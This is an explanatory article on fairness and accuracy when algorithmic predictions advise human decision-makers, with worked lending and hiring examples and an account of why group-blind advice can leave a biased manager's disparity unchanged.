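# Fairness and Accuracy When Algorithms Advise Human Decision-Makers

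## Predictions that decide and predictions that advise

Algorithmic decision support is the use of statistical predictions to inform people's decisions. A program uses records of past cases to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, a defendant to be arrested again or a patient to have a disease. A loan officer, judge or doctor then decides what to do. Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and child protection agencies all work this way to some degree. The practice raises questions about whether the decisions are accurate and whether they are fair to groups such as women and men. Much of the research on both questions studies the prediction alone and leaves out the person who makes the decision.

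In a simple lending case, a woman applies to an American bank for a home loan. The loan officer sees the income, debts and repayment record in her file, along with a score from the bank's software that puts her chance of default at 10 percent. The software did not use her sex. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from taking sex into account in any system of evaluating creditworthiness. But the officer still knows her sex. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires home lenders to ask applicants for their sex so that regulators can check for discrimination. If she applies in person and declines to answer, the lender must note it from her appearance or surname as far as possible.

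The score leaves out her sex, so if the bank lent by score alone, a man with an identical file would get the same score and the same terms. But the officer makes the decision, and he can know her sex even though the rules forbid him to weigh it. He may think that women repay more reliably than men, or less reliably, and adjust the 10 percent in his head. Or he may assume that the software has already allowed for sex and leave the number alone.

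### Prediction, disparity, risk

X stands for the recorded features in a file, G for the applicant's group (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) and Y for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). An algorithm learns a rule f from training data, which are past cases with known features and outcomes, and often known groups. The rule turns a new file into a prediction. The prediction is group-blind if it uses only the features, f(x), and group-aware if it also uses the group, f(x, g). Only a group-aware prediction can differ between two people who have the same features but belong to different groups.

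A prediction that is blind to sex or race can still carry information about them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that ignoring these attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other features, called proxies, can often be used to guess them. Part-time income could be a proxy for sex wherever more women than men work part-time.

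In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) write d(x, g) for the decision about a person with features x in group g. We can think of this decision as a number on the same scale as the outcome. For a loan, it is the chance of default that the bank acts on when it sets the terms.

- Disparity is d(x, 1) − d(x, 0), the difference between the decisions for a woman and a man whose files are the same.
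- Risk is E[(Y − d(X, G))²], the expected squared error of the decision. Lower risk means higher accuracy.

Risk in this statistical sense is different from the chance of default, which lenders also call risk. Disparity is also different from a gap in overall approval rates. A bank that approves women at a lower rate than men may have no disparity if women's files differ from men's in income or debts.

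An error gap is a difference between groups in how often, or how badly, decisions are wrong. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe an algorithm's performance by a pair of errors, one for each group.

A made-up example shows that the disparity can be zero when the error gap is not. Suppose that among people with the same file, 8 percent of women and 12 percent of men default, and the bank acts on an estimate of 10 percent for everyone. The disparity is then zero. Of 100 women, 92 repay, and for them the decision is off by 0.10. The other 8 default, and for them it is off by 0.90. The expected squared error for women is therefore 0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.81 = 0.074. For men it is 0.88 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.81 = 0.106. With equal numbers of women and men, the risk is 0.090 and the error gap is 0.032.

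The bank misjudges both groups by the same two percentage points. The error gap arises because men's repayment is harder to predict in this example. Nearly all of the 0.090 also comes from this difficulty of prediction, since nobody can say which individuals will default. An error gap alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has treated a group badly.

### Three meanings of fairness

On one view, fairness is equal treatment, which means that people with the same recorded features x should get the same decision whatever their group. The disparity should then be zero for every x. If the officer charges a man 9 percent interest and a woman with the same file 11 percent, the disparity in rates is two percentage points, regardless of which of them later repays.

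In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2021) gave 334 employees of a large Turkish bank real loan applications from its archive. They randomly assigned each application a male or a female name, so some bankers saw a man's name and others saw a woman's name on the same file. Approval rates hardly differed. But the bankers were 26 percent more likely to require a guarantor (a third person who takes legal responsibility for the debt) for approval when the name was a woman's, a disparity that approval rates alone would not have shown.

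A different view compares people by what they turn out to do. Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, require that among people with the same true outcome the prediction is distributed alike in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ, this means

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Suppose 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men will default. A program flags half of the people who will default in each group (5 women and 10 men) and wrongly flags a tenth of those who will repay (9 of 90 women and 8 of 80 men). The error rates are equal, but two people with the same file x may still fare differently because the condition doesn't refer to x.

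Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. If 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 10 percent, about 10 in each group should default. If only 7 of the women do, the score overstates women's chance of default. The flags in the previous example fail this test, since 5 of the 14 flagged women default (36 percent), compared with 10 of the 18 flagged men (56 percent). This failure reflects a general conflict between calibration and a version of equal error rates, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* to hold outside two special cases.

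Calibration affects how a person uses a score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a score is miscalibrated, so that the same number stands for different probabilities in two groups, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently depending on their group.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found miscalibration of this kind in the records of a US online lending platform, which by law leaves sex out of its scoring. The lender withheld its own score, so they rebuilt one from the same inputs. The rebuilt score slightly overstated women's chance of default. The lender's interest rates were consistent with this, since women defaulted less often than men at any given rate, and loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year, compared with 8.3 percent for loans to men. Adding sex and race to the rebuilt model brought its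 estimates into line with actual defaults, but then two applicants with the same file could get different scores if they differed in sex or race.

The same change to a score can make it fairer in one sense and less fair in another, so a result about what must be given up for "fairness", or what improves it, depends on which sense is meant. The dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again, involved two compatible findings about different senses of fairness. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, critics showed that the program overrated the danger from Black defendants more often than from white ones, while its defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

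### Automation and assistance

Under automation, the prediction is the decision. For example, the lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited approves and prices loans with no human intervention. In symbols, d(x, g) = f(x) if the prediction is blind and d(x, g) = f(x, g) if it is aware. A blind prediction therefore guarantees zero disparity by definition.

When an algorithm advises, a person such as a home-loan officer sees the prediction and makes the decision. CHDS's *Fairness of Machine-Assisted Decisions*, a Harvard summary of a seminar by Spiess, distinguishes algorithms that decide the course of action from algorithms that help people reach a decision. With an advisory algorithm, the decision is d(x, g) = h(f(x), x, g), where f is the algorithm's rule and h describes how the officer uses the score, the file and knowledge of the applicant's sex. Even if f is blind to sex, h may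 not be, so the guarantee no longer holds and the disparity can take any sign. In Gillis and colleagues' formal model of h, the person starts with beliefs and revises them after seeing the prediction.

In practice, the difference between predictions that decide and predictions that advise is a matter of degree. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report that appeared online in 2025, notes that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's output because they lack time or skill, or want to limit their own responsibility. If an officer always does so, the decision is in effect automated. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court held that a score itself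 counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether lenders do so can hardly be determined from the score alone, and the judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

### From data to decision

A bank records past borrowers' features and whether they repaid. A designer chooses which of those features the algorithm may use, and the algorithm learns f. The software applies f to a new applicant and shows the officer the result. The officer combines it with what he sees and believes, weighs it against what he wants, and decides. A fault can enter at any step, and a later step can correct it or make it worse. *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from Queen's University in Canada, therefore concludes that evaluating the model is no substitute for evaluating the decision process around it.

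Five features of the decision environment, meaning the setting rather than the applicant's file, govern what happens along the chain.

Human decision-makers don't always see which group an applicant belongs to. A loan officer who meets the applicant in person does, but a lender who takes applications through a website without video may not, and the CFPB does not require that lender to guess when the applicant leaves the question blank. Designers can also limit what else the decision-maker sees. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models a program that reads a whole job application and picks out a few details, which are all that the hiring manager sees.

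The believed gap is the difference the decision-maker expects between groups before seeing any prediction. A loan officer may expect women to default three percentage points less often than men with the same file when the true difference is five points, or zero. His beliefs about the score also matter, above all whether he knows that it leaves out sex.

The definition of risk treats equal errors in opposite directions as equally bad, but in most jobs the decision-maker has more reason to avoid one than the other. In Brock and De Haas's experiment, which modelled its rewards on the bank's own incentive scheme, bankers lost points for approving a loan that had gone bad but lost none for rejecting a good one. The algorithm's designer may also have different aims from the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* assumes that the two share the same aims, whereas Liang and colleagues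 allow their aims to conflict.

The person may also be prejudiced and wish to treat a group worse for reasons other than a belief about outcomes. Economists call this taste-based discrimination and contrast it with statistical discrimination, which uses the group as a clue to something unobserved. The distinction matters because better data can correct a belief but will not change a prejudice, yet the two are hard to tell apart. The Turkish bankers did not rate women as less likely to repay than equivalent men, which is evidence against an ordinary belief about default. Brock and De Haas nevertheless attribute the extra guarantor demands to inaccurate beliefs in the form of stereotypes, because the demands were concentrated among bankers who more readily associated careers with men in a timed word-sorting test. The association measured by that test could accompany either a mistaken belief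 or a dislike.

When an algorithm only advises, its effect depends on whether the person follows the advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reviews earlier findings that some people discount an algorithm after watching it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative, while others give its advice more weight than the same advice from a person. It also cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. For fairness, the main concern is selective compliance, in which a person follows the advice for some people and not for others. For example, a loan officer might accept low default scores for men but second-guess them for women.

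The data behind a prediction may not be sound. A bank observes repayment only for the people it lent to. Court tools typically predict arrest, which depends on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. Even group membership may be an estimate. The platform in the study by Coots and colleagues could not lawfully collect applicants' sex, so it inferred sex from first names for the audit.

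Which of the familiar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness remain, disappear or reverse when a prediction advises a person instead of replacing one? How do the quality of the data and the person's view of the group, beliefs, aims and compliance determine whether giving the algorithm group information improves or worsens the final decisions?

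## The trade-off when the prediction is the decision

When decisions are automated, a group-blind prediction guarantees zero disparity but usually loses some accuracy. If women and men with the same file differ in their average outcome, a single prediction will be too low for one group and too high for the other. The size of this loss depends heavily on how many past cases the algorithm can learn from, and with few cases there may be no loss.

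### Two averages

In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis and colleagues work out this trade-off for a very simple algorithm, an average of past outcomes. Suppose an employer wants to predict how applicants with identical files will score on a test at the end of their training. Half of these applicants are women and half are men. Women's true average is Δ points higher than men's, and scores within each group have standard deviation σ. The employer has n past cases, n/2 from each group.

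The group-aware prediction is the average past score in the applicant's own group. It is right on average for both groups, so its expected disparity is Δ. Individual scores vary around their group's true average with variance σ², which no prediction can remove. The average of n/2 past scores also differs from the true group average by chance, with variance σ²/(n/2) = 2σ²/n. The risk is the sum of these two variances, σ²(1 + 2/n).

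The blind prediction is the average of all n scores, and its disparity is 0. On average it falls midway between the two group means, Δ/2 from each, which adds Δ²/4 to the squared error. But it uses twice as many cases, so sampling error adds only σ²/n. The risk is Δ²/4 + σ²(1 + 1/n).

The blind risk minus the aware risk is Δ²/4 − σ²/n, which is positive only if Δ > 2σ/√n. Above this threshold, the employer faces a trade-off because the aware average is more accurate but the blind average is more equal. Below it, the blind average is both more equal and more accurate, because pooling the groups reduces noise by more than it distorts the prediction.

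The threshold 2σ/√n is also the standard error of the estimated gap, meaning the typical distance between the gap in the employer's records and the true gap. So group information improves the average only if the true gap is larger than that error.

With σ = 10 and n = 100, the threshold is 2 points. The results for a true gap of 4 points and a true gap of 1 point are:

| True gap Δ | Blind disparity | Blind risk | Expected aware disparity | Aware risk |
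|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 + 101 = 105 | 4 | 102 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 + 101 = 101.25 | 1 | 102 |

Dropping sex raises the risk by about 3 percent when the gap is 4 points, but lowers it slightly when the gap is 1 point. With a 1-point gap, the aware average would put men ahead of women in about 31 percent of samples of this size, although women score higher. These figures apply only if the employer uses the average as it stands, and would change if the reader had mistaken beliefs.

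The trade-off returns with more data. With a gap of 1 point, the two averages are equally accurate at n = 400, and the aware one is more accurate in larger samples. Gillis and colleagues show that in large samples any true gap makes the aware average more accurate for both women and men, though the blind average's errors for men are mostly in their favour.

The result for small gaps compares only two rules, but the employer could also choose a rule in between by keeping a fraction w of the estimated gap. The risk is then σ²(1 + 1/n) + (1 − w)²Δ²/4 + w²σ²/n. For a true gap of 1 point, the best choice is to keep a fifth of the estimated gap. This gives a risk of 101.2, compared with 101.25 for the blind average, and an expected disparity of 0.2 points. So a trade-off remains, but it is tiny, and the employer would need to know the true gap to choose the right fraction.

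### Too few records, or wrong ones

Scarce data also affects error gaps. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) consider a lender that must use one model for two groups and wants low errors and a small error gap. The frontier is the set of models that the lender cannot improve for one group without raising errors for the other or widening the error gap. Only a lender with unlimited data could find the frontier exactly. A model fitted to a limited sample falls short of it, with uneven effects on the two groups. Errors can rise for one group and fall for the other even when the overall loss hardly changes.

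A lender in this position can reduce its overall loss by collecting more data. If it knows how features are distributed in each group, Fallah and colleagues advise it to take more cases from a group whose features vary more or whose errors it weights more heavily. If it doesn't, and the two groups' features predict default very differently, they advise taking similar numbers from both. These are theoretical results for linear models, but there is some practical evidence that more data can improve both accuracy and fairness. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers automated the labelling of what people did after release, which gave them far more outcomes to learn from. Predictions improved and the gaps in error rates narrowed.

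The employer's records could also be wrong. Suppose the true average is 62 points for both women and men, but examiners have marked men 4 points too low. The records then show 62 for women and 58 for men, as they would if the true gap were 4 points. Judged by these records, the aware average has a risk of 102 and the blind one 105, so leaving out sex seems to reduce accuracy.

The order reverses when the predictions are judged by the true scores. The aware average is right for women but 4 points too low for men, which adds (0 + 16)/2 = 8 and brings its risk to 110. The blind average predicts 60 for everyone, which is 2 points too low, so it adds 4 to 101 for a risk of 105. Dropping sex therefore lowers the risk by 5, although it appears to raise it by 3 when judged by the records. Gillis and colleagues leave biased data out of their model but note that excluding group membership can make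 predictions more accurate when the data are biased.

Errors of this kind can do a lot of harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled 20, 80 or 100 percent of the positive cases in the disadvantaged group as negative before training its models. This damaged fairness, measured by how often the models recognised true positives in each group, considerably more than removing members of the group from the training data did. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reviews earlier work in which fairness constraints raised accuracy when the models were tested on unbiased data. It also cites an argument that the trade-off is a false notion when the test data are as biased as the training data.

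This argument is sound but hard to use, because outside a simulation the employer has only the marks that the examiners gave. Ignoring sex is also a crude remedy for bad records. If women truly average 62 and men 58, but lenient marking has raised the men's recorded average to 62, both methods will predict about 62 for everyone, so leaving out sex does not correct the error.

### Slack in the model

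Designers face a trade-off between fairness and accuracy only if they already have the best available model. Others may be able to improve fairness without losing accuracy, because many models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple way to exploit this. They used the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training data and kept the version with the smallest difference in selection rates between groups. On fresh test data, this difference shrank on average as they trained more versions, with no loss in the model's usefulness to the firm.

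They also calculated when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. Suppose there are 500 loan applicants in each of two groups, and 250 in one and 150 in the other would repay. A perfect prediction would approve 50 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. If a model's score is the share of repayers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, the best rule with equal approval rates approves all the repayers and 100 of the second group's defaulters. There are 600 defaulters across both groups, so this rule scores 1 − 100/600, or about 0.83. For any model that scores lower, some rule with equal approval rates does at least as well.

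Few real models would score above 0.83. However, the calculation assumes that a rule could pick out individual repayers and defaulters, which no lender can do. It shows that a less discriminatory rule is mathematically possible, but as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one.

A more direct way to measure slack is to estimate the best possible result and see how far existing methods fall short. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, did this for the Adult data, a set of images and a synthetic population. They estimated the lowest achievable error for each permitted difference between groups, either in selection rates or in the share of true positives found. Every method they compared had higher error than this, except one that calculates a different lower bound.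 Many methods fell short of the best achievable accuracy even with no fairness requirement, so some of the accuracy that users appear to give up for fairness is lost because the method is poor. But they also found that the lowest achievable error generally rises as the fairness requirement gets stricter.

Results on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants show that the accuracy lost by making a model fairer can depend heavily on the method. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), an unconstrained model was right in 68.1 percent of cases, and the share of actual positives it identified differed by 0.242 between the two groups. The proposed method cut that difference to 0.130 and was still right in 67.8 percent of cases, a loss smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the figures. Two older methods lost eight or nine percentage points of accuracy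 and still left differences above 0.2.

### How large is the trade-off in practice?

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) is an influential challenge to the idea of large trade-offs. It covers four settings in which there was not enough help or staff time for everyone. In Johnson County, Kansas, for example, a mental health programme could contact only 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The other settings were housing inspections in San Jose, pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school projects seeking donations on a crowdfunding site.

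The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that really had the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by comparing groups on recall, the share of all cases with that outcome that the program selected. In Kansas, recall was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others, and the differences in El Salvador were larger. The researchers then gave each group its own cutoff score, chosen on earlier data to equalise recall, and tested the cutoffs on later data. The differences in recall shrank substantially. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84).

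Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the short lists helped keep the loss of accuracy small. When a program selects only the people with the highest scores, there are many true positives just below the cutoff as well as just above it, so replacing some people from one group with some from another reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger losses where a program selects more people, or where the data predict outcomes much less well for one group.

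However, the correction narrowed the gap in recall by using separate cutoffs, so two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. The results are good evidence that unequal recall can be corrected with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy would be lost under a rule that ignores group membership.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found gains in both accuracy and fairness on a much larger scale in US property tax, where a home's assessed value largely determines the tax bill. They treated a system as unfair, or regressive, if it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Using 26 million sales, they built two models for each county, one with three property features and one with all available features. Using all the features significantly changed both accuracy and fairness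 in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of these. Adding neighbourhood data from the Census to existing assessments produced significant changes in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both measures improved in 229 of these.

Models with little information tend to estimate home values too close to the local average, so they overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. Better information corrects both errors. Appeals by homeowners, however, can make assessments more accurate and more regressive at once, because successful appeals correct real overvaluations, but mostly for the rich. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

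Smith and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for agencies whose models are already close to the best achievable. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe that limit for yes-or-no decisions. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best rules set a separate cutoff for each group on people's probability of success. The limit depends on the population, the decision-maker's aims and the fairness measure, so a better algorithm can get closer to it but cannot change it. The best rule can even select people with a low probability of success over people with a high one, as it did in an artificial example that could describe a treatment that helps the sick and harms the healthy.

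The loss of accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), requiring equal selection rates tends to reduce accuracy, while requiring equal error rates often reduces it only slightly. This makes sense because perfect predictions have equal error rates, but they select groups at different rates whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

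The evidence for negligible trade-offs is therefore compatible with the evidence for real ones. Many models in use are well short of the limit, and better data or methods can make them both fairer and more accurate. At the limit, more fairness generally reduces accuracy, and the best rules for closing gaps between groups treat people differently according to their group. A designer who insists on zero disparity also gives up those rules.

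### What proxies bring back

Even with zero disparity, women and men can get different predictions on average, because their files may differ. Suppose again that women average 62 on the employer's test and men 58, and that the employer has plenty of data. The files now record whether each applicant has worked part-time, as 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men have. Part-time work doesn't help predict the score once we know the applicant's sex. A blind algorithm will still use it, because most part-timers are women. Part-timers therefore average 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 58 = 61.2, while full-timers average 58.8.

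The average prediction is then 60.72 for women and 59.28 for men. The gap is back up to 1.44 points, more than a third of the original 4, although the disparity is still exactly zero. The prediction also regains some of the lost accuracy. Its risk is 102.56, compared with 104 for a single average and 100 for a prediction that uses sex. But the individual results are odd. A woman who has always worked full-time gets a prediction of 58.8, more than 3 points below the actual average for women, because her work history resembles that of most men.

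Wilms and Heitz examined a real algorithm that does this too. Other researchers had trained it on the Adult data without the protected attribute, but had instructed it to reduce the difference in selection rates. It applied roughly separate cutoffs to the two groups because other features indicated which group a person belonged to. Wilms and Heitz call this a single anecdotal observation, though they expect other methods that seek the best trade-off to behave the same way. They also ask whether the law should treat such an algorithm differently from one that sets separate cutoffs openly.

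Proxies can also help a disadvantaged group. Smith and colleagues added Census data to property assessments. Although the data left out race, adding it lowered assessed values, and therefore taxes, on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black. It also made assessments there more accurate.

An employer who also wants women and men to have the same average prediction could drop part-time work from the files, which would raise the risk to 104 again. The employer could instead adjust the predictions by sex, but then a woman and a man with the same file would get different predictions.

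## What changes when the reader of the prediction holds mistaken beliefs

When a person reads the prediction and then decides, a group-blind prediction no longer guarantees zero disparity. It can lead to decisions that are both more unequal and less accurate than a group-aware prediction would. This happens when the reader starts out overestimating the difference between two groups, because a blind prediction gives the reader no reason to revise that estimate.

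Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess prove this in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, using the same averages of past scores that gave the employer a trade-off under automation. They add the mistaken belief, and there is some evidence that people hold such beliefs. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, cite findings that users of the website StackExchange seem to misjudge women's and men's abilities, and that employers and bail judges misjudge racial differences in crime. They also note that most research on statistical discrimination has assumed people judge the groups correctly.

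### A manager with a prior

The employer's applicants still have identical files. Women truly average 62 points on the test and men 58 (Δ = 4), with σ = 10 and n = 100 past cases, 50 from each group. But now a hiring manager interviews each applicant, learns the applicant's sex, and makes the final estimate of the score.

Before seeing any prediction, the manager has a prior belief about each group's true average. In the model, this prior is a normal distribution with mean β(g), his best guess for group g, and variance τ², where τ measures how unsure he is. The believed gap is δ = β(1) − β(0), and the midpoint β̄ is his belief about the overall level. His beliefs about the two groups are independent, so learning something unexpected about women would not change his view of men.

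Suppose the manager expects 65 points from women and 55 from men, with τ = 5. He is right about the overall level (β̄ = 60), but he believes the gap is 10 points, which is two and a half times the true gap. His mistake favours women over men. The arithmetic is the same if the labels are swapped and the manager exaggerates men's lead instead.

The manager then receives one number for the applicant, either the blind average of all 100 past scores or the aware average of the 50 scores from the applicant's own group. He knows which kind it is and how many cases went into it. He uses Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with his prior belief, then chooses the mean of his revised belief as his estimate because it minimises expected squared error. He has no wish to favour or harm anyone, so any disparity comes from his beliefs and the data.

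### What he can learn from each prediction

With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the prior guess and the evidence, and the more precise of the two gets more weight. The aware average of 50 scores has a sampling variance of 2σ²/n = 2, while the manager's prior has a variance of 25. The weight on the prediction is therefore 25/27, or about 93 percent. In general it is

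w = (n/2)τ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²).

The weight rises with the number of past cases and with the manager's own uncertainty. For women, his estimate is on average 2/27 of the way from the true 62 back towards his prior guess of 65, which makes 62.2. For men it is 57.8. The expected disparity is

(1 − w)δ + wΔ = (σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²) = (1,000 + 5,000) / 1,350 ≈ 4.4.

So aware advice removes all but about 0.4 points of the 6-point exaggeration. With only 10 past cases the disparity would be 6.7, and with 1,000 it would be 4.05. A more stubborn manager learns less from the same records, so if τ were 1 instead of 5, the disparity with 100 cases would still be 8.

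These figures are averages over the sets of records the employer might have. The gap in any one set typically differs from the true gap by about 2 points. Aware advice would leave a disparity above 10 points only if the recorded gap also exceeded 10 points, which is three standard errors above the true gap. About one set of records in 740 would have a gap that large.

The pull towards the truth does not depend on normal distributions. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) show that when two people have different priors, the first expects new evidence, on average, to move the second's best guess towards her own but not past it. She expects more informative evidence to move it further. Someone nearly certain of the true averages would therefore expect aware advice to bring the manager closer to the truth about each group. The theorem requires, broadly, that one person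 consistently leans towards higher values than the other and that higher readings point towards higher values. It also concerns only the average effect, and a particular piece of evidence can drive two people further apart.

The blind average estimates the midpoint of the two group averages, so the manager can't work out each group's average from it. If the blind average is 60, the groups could average 65 and 55, 62 and 58, or 60 and 60. Because all three pairs fit equally well, a manager who already believes the first will keep believing it.

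He can still correct his belief about the overall level. His prior variance for the midpoint is τ²/2 = 12.5 and the blind average has a sampling variance of σ²/n = 1, so the weight on the prediction is 12.5/13.5, which is again w. If the blind average came out at 61, he would raise both estimates by 0.93 points, to 65.93 for women and 55.93 for men. The difference between them would still be exactly 10. In symbols, his decision after seeing a blind average f is

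d(g) = (1 − w)β̄ + wf ± δ/2,

with a plus for women and a minus for men. The data affect only the first two terms.

The gap stays at exactly δ because the decision-maker is equally unsure about both groups' averages. If he knew men's average well and women's poorly, he would attribute most of any surprise to women's average, and the gap would change.

The manager also sees only one prediction, which matters because comparing blind predictions across files could reveal the gap between women and men. Gillis and colleagues assume he sees only one because the full set may be unavailable to him or too complex to learn from. In the earlier example with part-time work, the blind prediction was 61.2 for part-timers, 80 percent of whom were women, and 58.8 for full-timers, 20 percent of whom were women. A manager who saw both numbers, knew these shares and knew that part-time work has no effect of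 its own could divide the difference of 2.4 by 0.6, the difference in the shares of women, and get the true gap of 4.

### Disparity and risk in the example

Every risk in this example includes the unpredictable variation σ² = 100. The rest depends on the errors in the manager's beliefs and on sampling noise. If μ̄ is the true midpoint, the formulas that Gillis and colleagues derive can be written as follows:

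- No advice: σ² + (μ̄ − β̄)² + (δ − Δ)²/4
- Blind advice: σ² + (1 − w)²(μ̄ − β̄)² + (δ − Δ)²/4 + w²σ²/n
- Aware advice: σ² + (1 − w)²[(μ̄ − β̄)² + (δ − Δ)²/4] + 2w²σ²/n

The term (μ̄ − β̄)² measures the manager's error about the overall level, which is zero here because his estimate is correct. The term (δ − Δ)²/4 measures his error about the gap. Without advice he overestimates women by 3 points and underestimates men by 3, so this term is 9. Blind advice shrinks only the first term, while aware advice shrinks both.

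| Who decides | Expected disparity | Cost of misjudging the gap | Sampling noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind prediction, automated | 0 | 4 | 1 | 105 |
| Aware prediction, automated | 4 | 0 | 2 | 102 |
| Manager without advice | 10 | 9 | 0 | 109 |
| Manager with blind advice | 10 | 9 | 0.86 | 109.86 |
| Manager with aware advice | 4.44 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 101.76 |

If the algorithm makes the decision itself, leaving sex out reduces the disparity but also reduces accuracy. But when the manager decides, leaving sex out raises the disparity from 4.4 to 10 and the risk from 101.8 to 109.9. The employer then doesn't have to choose between accuracy and a smaller disparity, because advice that takes sex into account improves both.

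Aware advice lowers women's average estimate from 65 to 62.2 and raises men's from 55 to 57.8, so it doesn't benefit every applicant. Escudé and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of pay. Better information about individual workers raises a group's average pay when firms underrate the group, but can lower it when they overrate the group. In one example, firms believe that three quarters of a group are productive when only one quarter are. If firms can't tell workers apart and pay each one the expected output, average pay is 0.75. If they can observe each worker's productivity, it falls to 0.25.

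### Why blind advice is slightly worse than none

Blind advice raises the risk from 109 to 109.86 because of sampling noise, even though the manager could always ignore the advice. His prior guess for the overall level happened to be exactly right, but he didn't know that, so he gave 93 percent of the weight to an average of 100 scores. That average is typically off by a point in either direction, and most of its error carried over into his estimates.

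He was right to use the advice, given what he believed. Under his beliefs, before he sees any prediction, his risk is 125 without advice, about 113.4 with blind advice and about 101.9 with aware advice. These figures average over all the group averages he thinks possible, whereas the table uses the true ones. Escudé and colleagues explain that the principle that more information cannot hurt a decision-maker depends on an accurate prior. When the prior is wrong, information can leave a person worse off even if he uses it perfectly.

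The harm in the example is small, and blind advice instead reduces the risk whenever the manager's belief about the overall level is off by more than about 0.93 points. Suppose he expects 60 from women and 50 from men, so that he is 5 points too low overall and still believes in a gap of 10. His risk without advice is then 134. Blind advice reduces it to about 110 and aware advice to about 101.9, but the disparity with blind advice is still 10.

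An employer who compared decisions before and after introducing the blind algorithm would therefore see a large gain in accuracy and no change in how the manager treats women and men with the same file. The employer would not learn from this comparison that aware advice could also have reduced the disparity.

### The two theorems

The example uses normal beliefs and a single kind of file. Gillis and colleagues go on to prove two general theorems that allow beliefs of other shapes and many kinds of file. They keep the assumptions that there are two groups and a finite number of possible files x, and that outcomes vary normally around each true average μ(x, g) with a known, constant variance. The theorems also depend on four conditions:

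- The algorithm has many past cases for every combination of file and group. The results describe what happens as n grows without limit.
- The decision-maker believes in a larger gap than the true one, Δ(x) = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0). For a smaller gap to mean a smaller disparity, the true gap must also be zero or run in the direction he expects.
- His prior leaves room for the truth, so that enough data can move it.
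- The training data are unbiased. They are independent draws from the same population as the applicants, with correctly recorded outcomes.

Let D₀(x), D₋(x) and D₊(x) be the disparities when the decision-maker gets no advice, blind advice and aware advice, and let R₋(x) and R₊(x) be the risks with blind and aware advice.

The first theorem, disparity reversal, concerns the final decisions about people with the same file. With enough data, aware advice leads to a smaller disparity than either blind advice or no advice:

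D₊(x) < D₋(x) and D₊(x) < D₀(x).

The second theorem, trade-off reversal, adds accuracy and compares assistance with automation. If the true gap is above zero and there are enough data, an automated blind prediction has a lower disparity and a higher risk than an automated aware one. With a person deciding, the blind prediction does worse on both:

D₋(x) > D₊(x) and R₋(x) > R₊(x).

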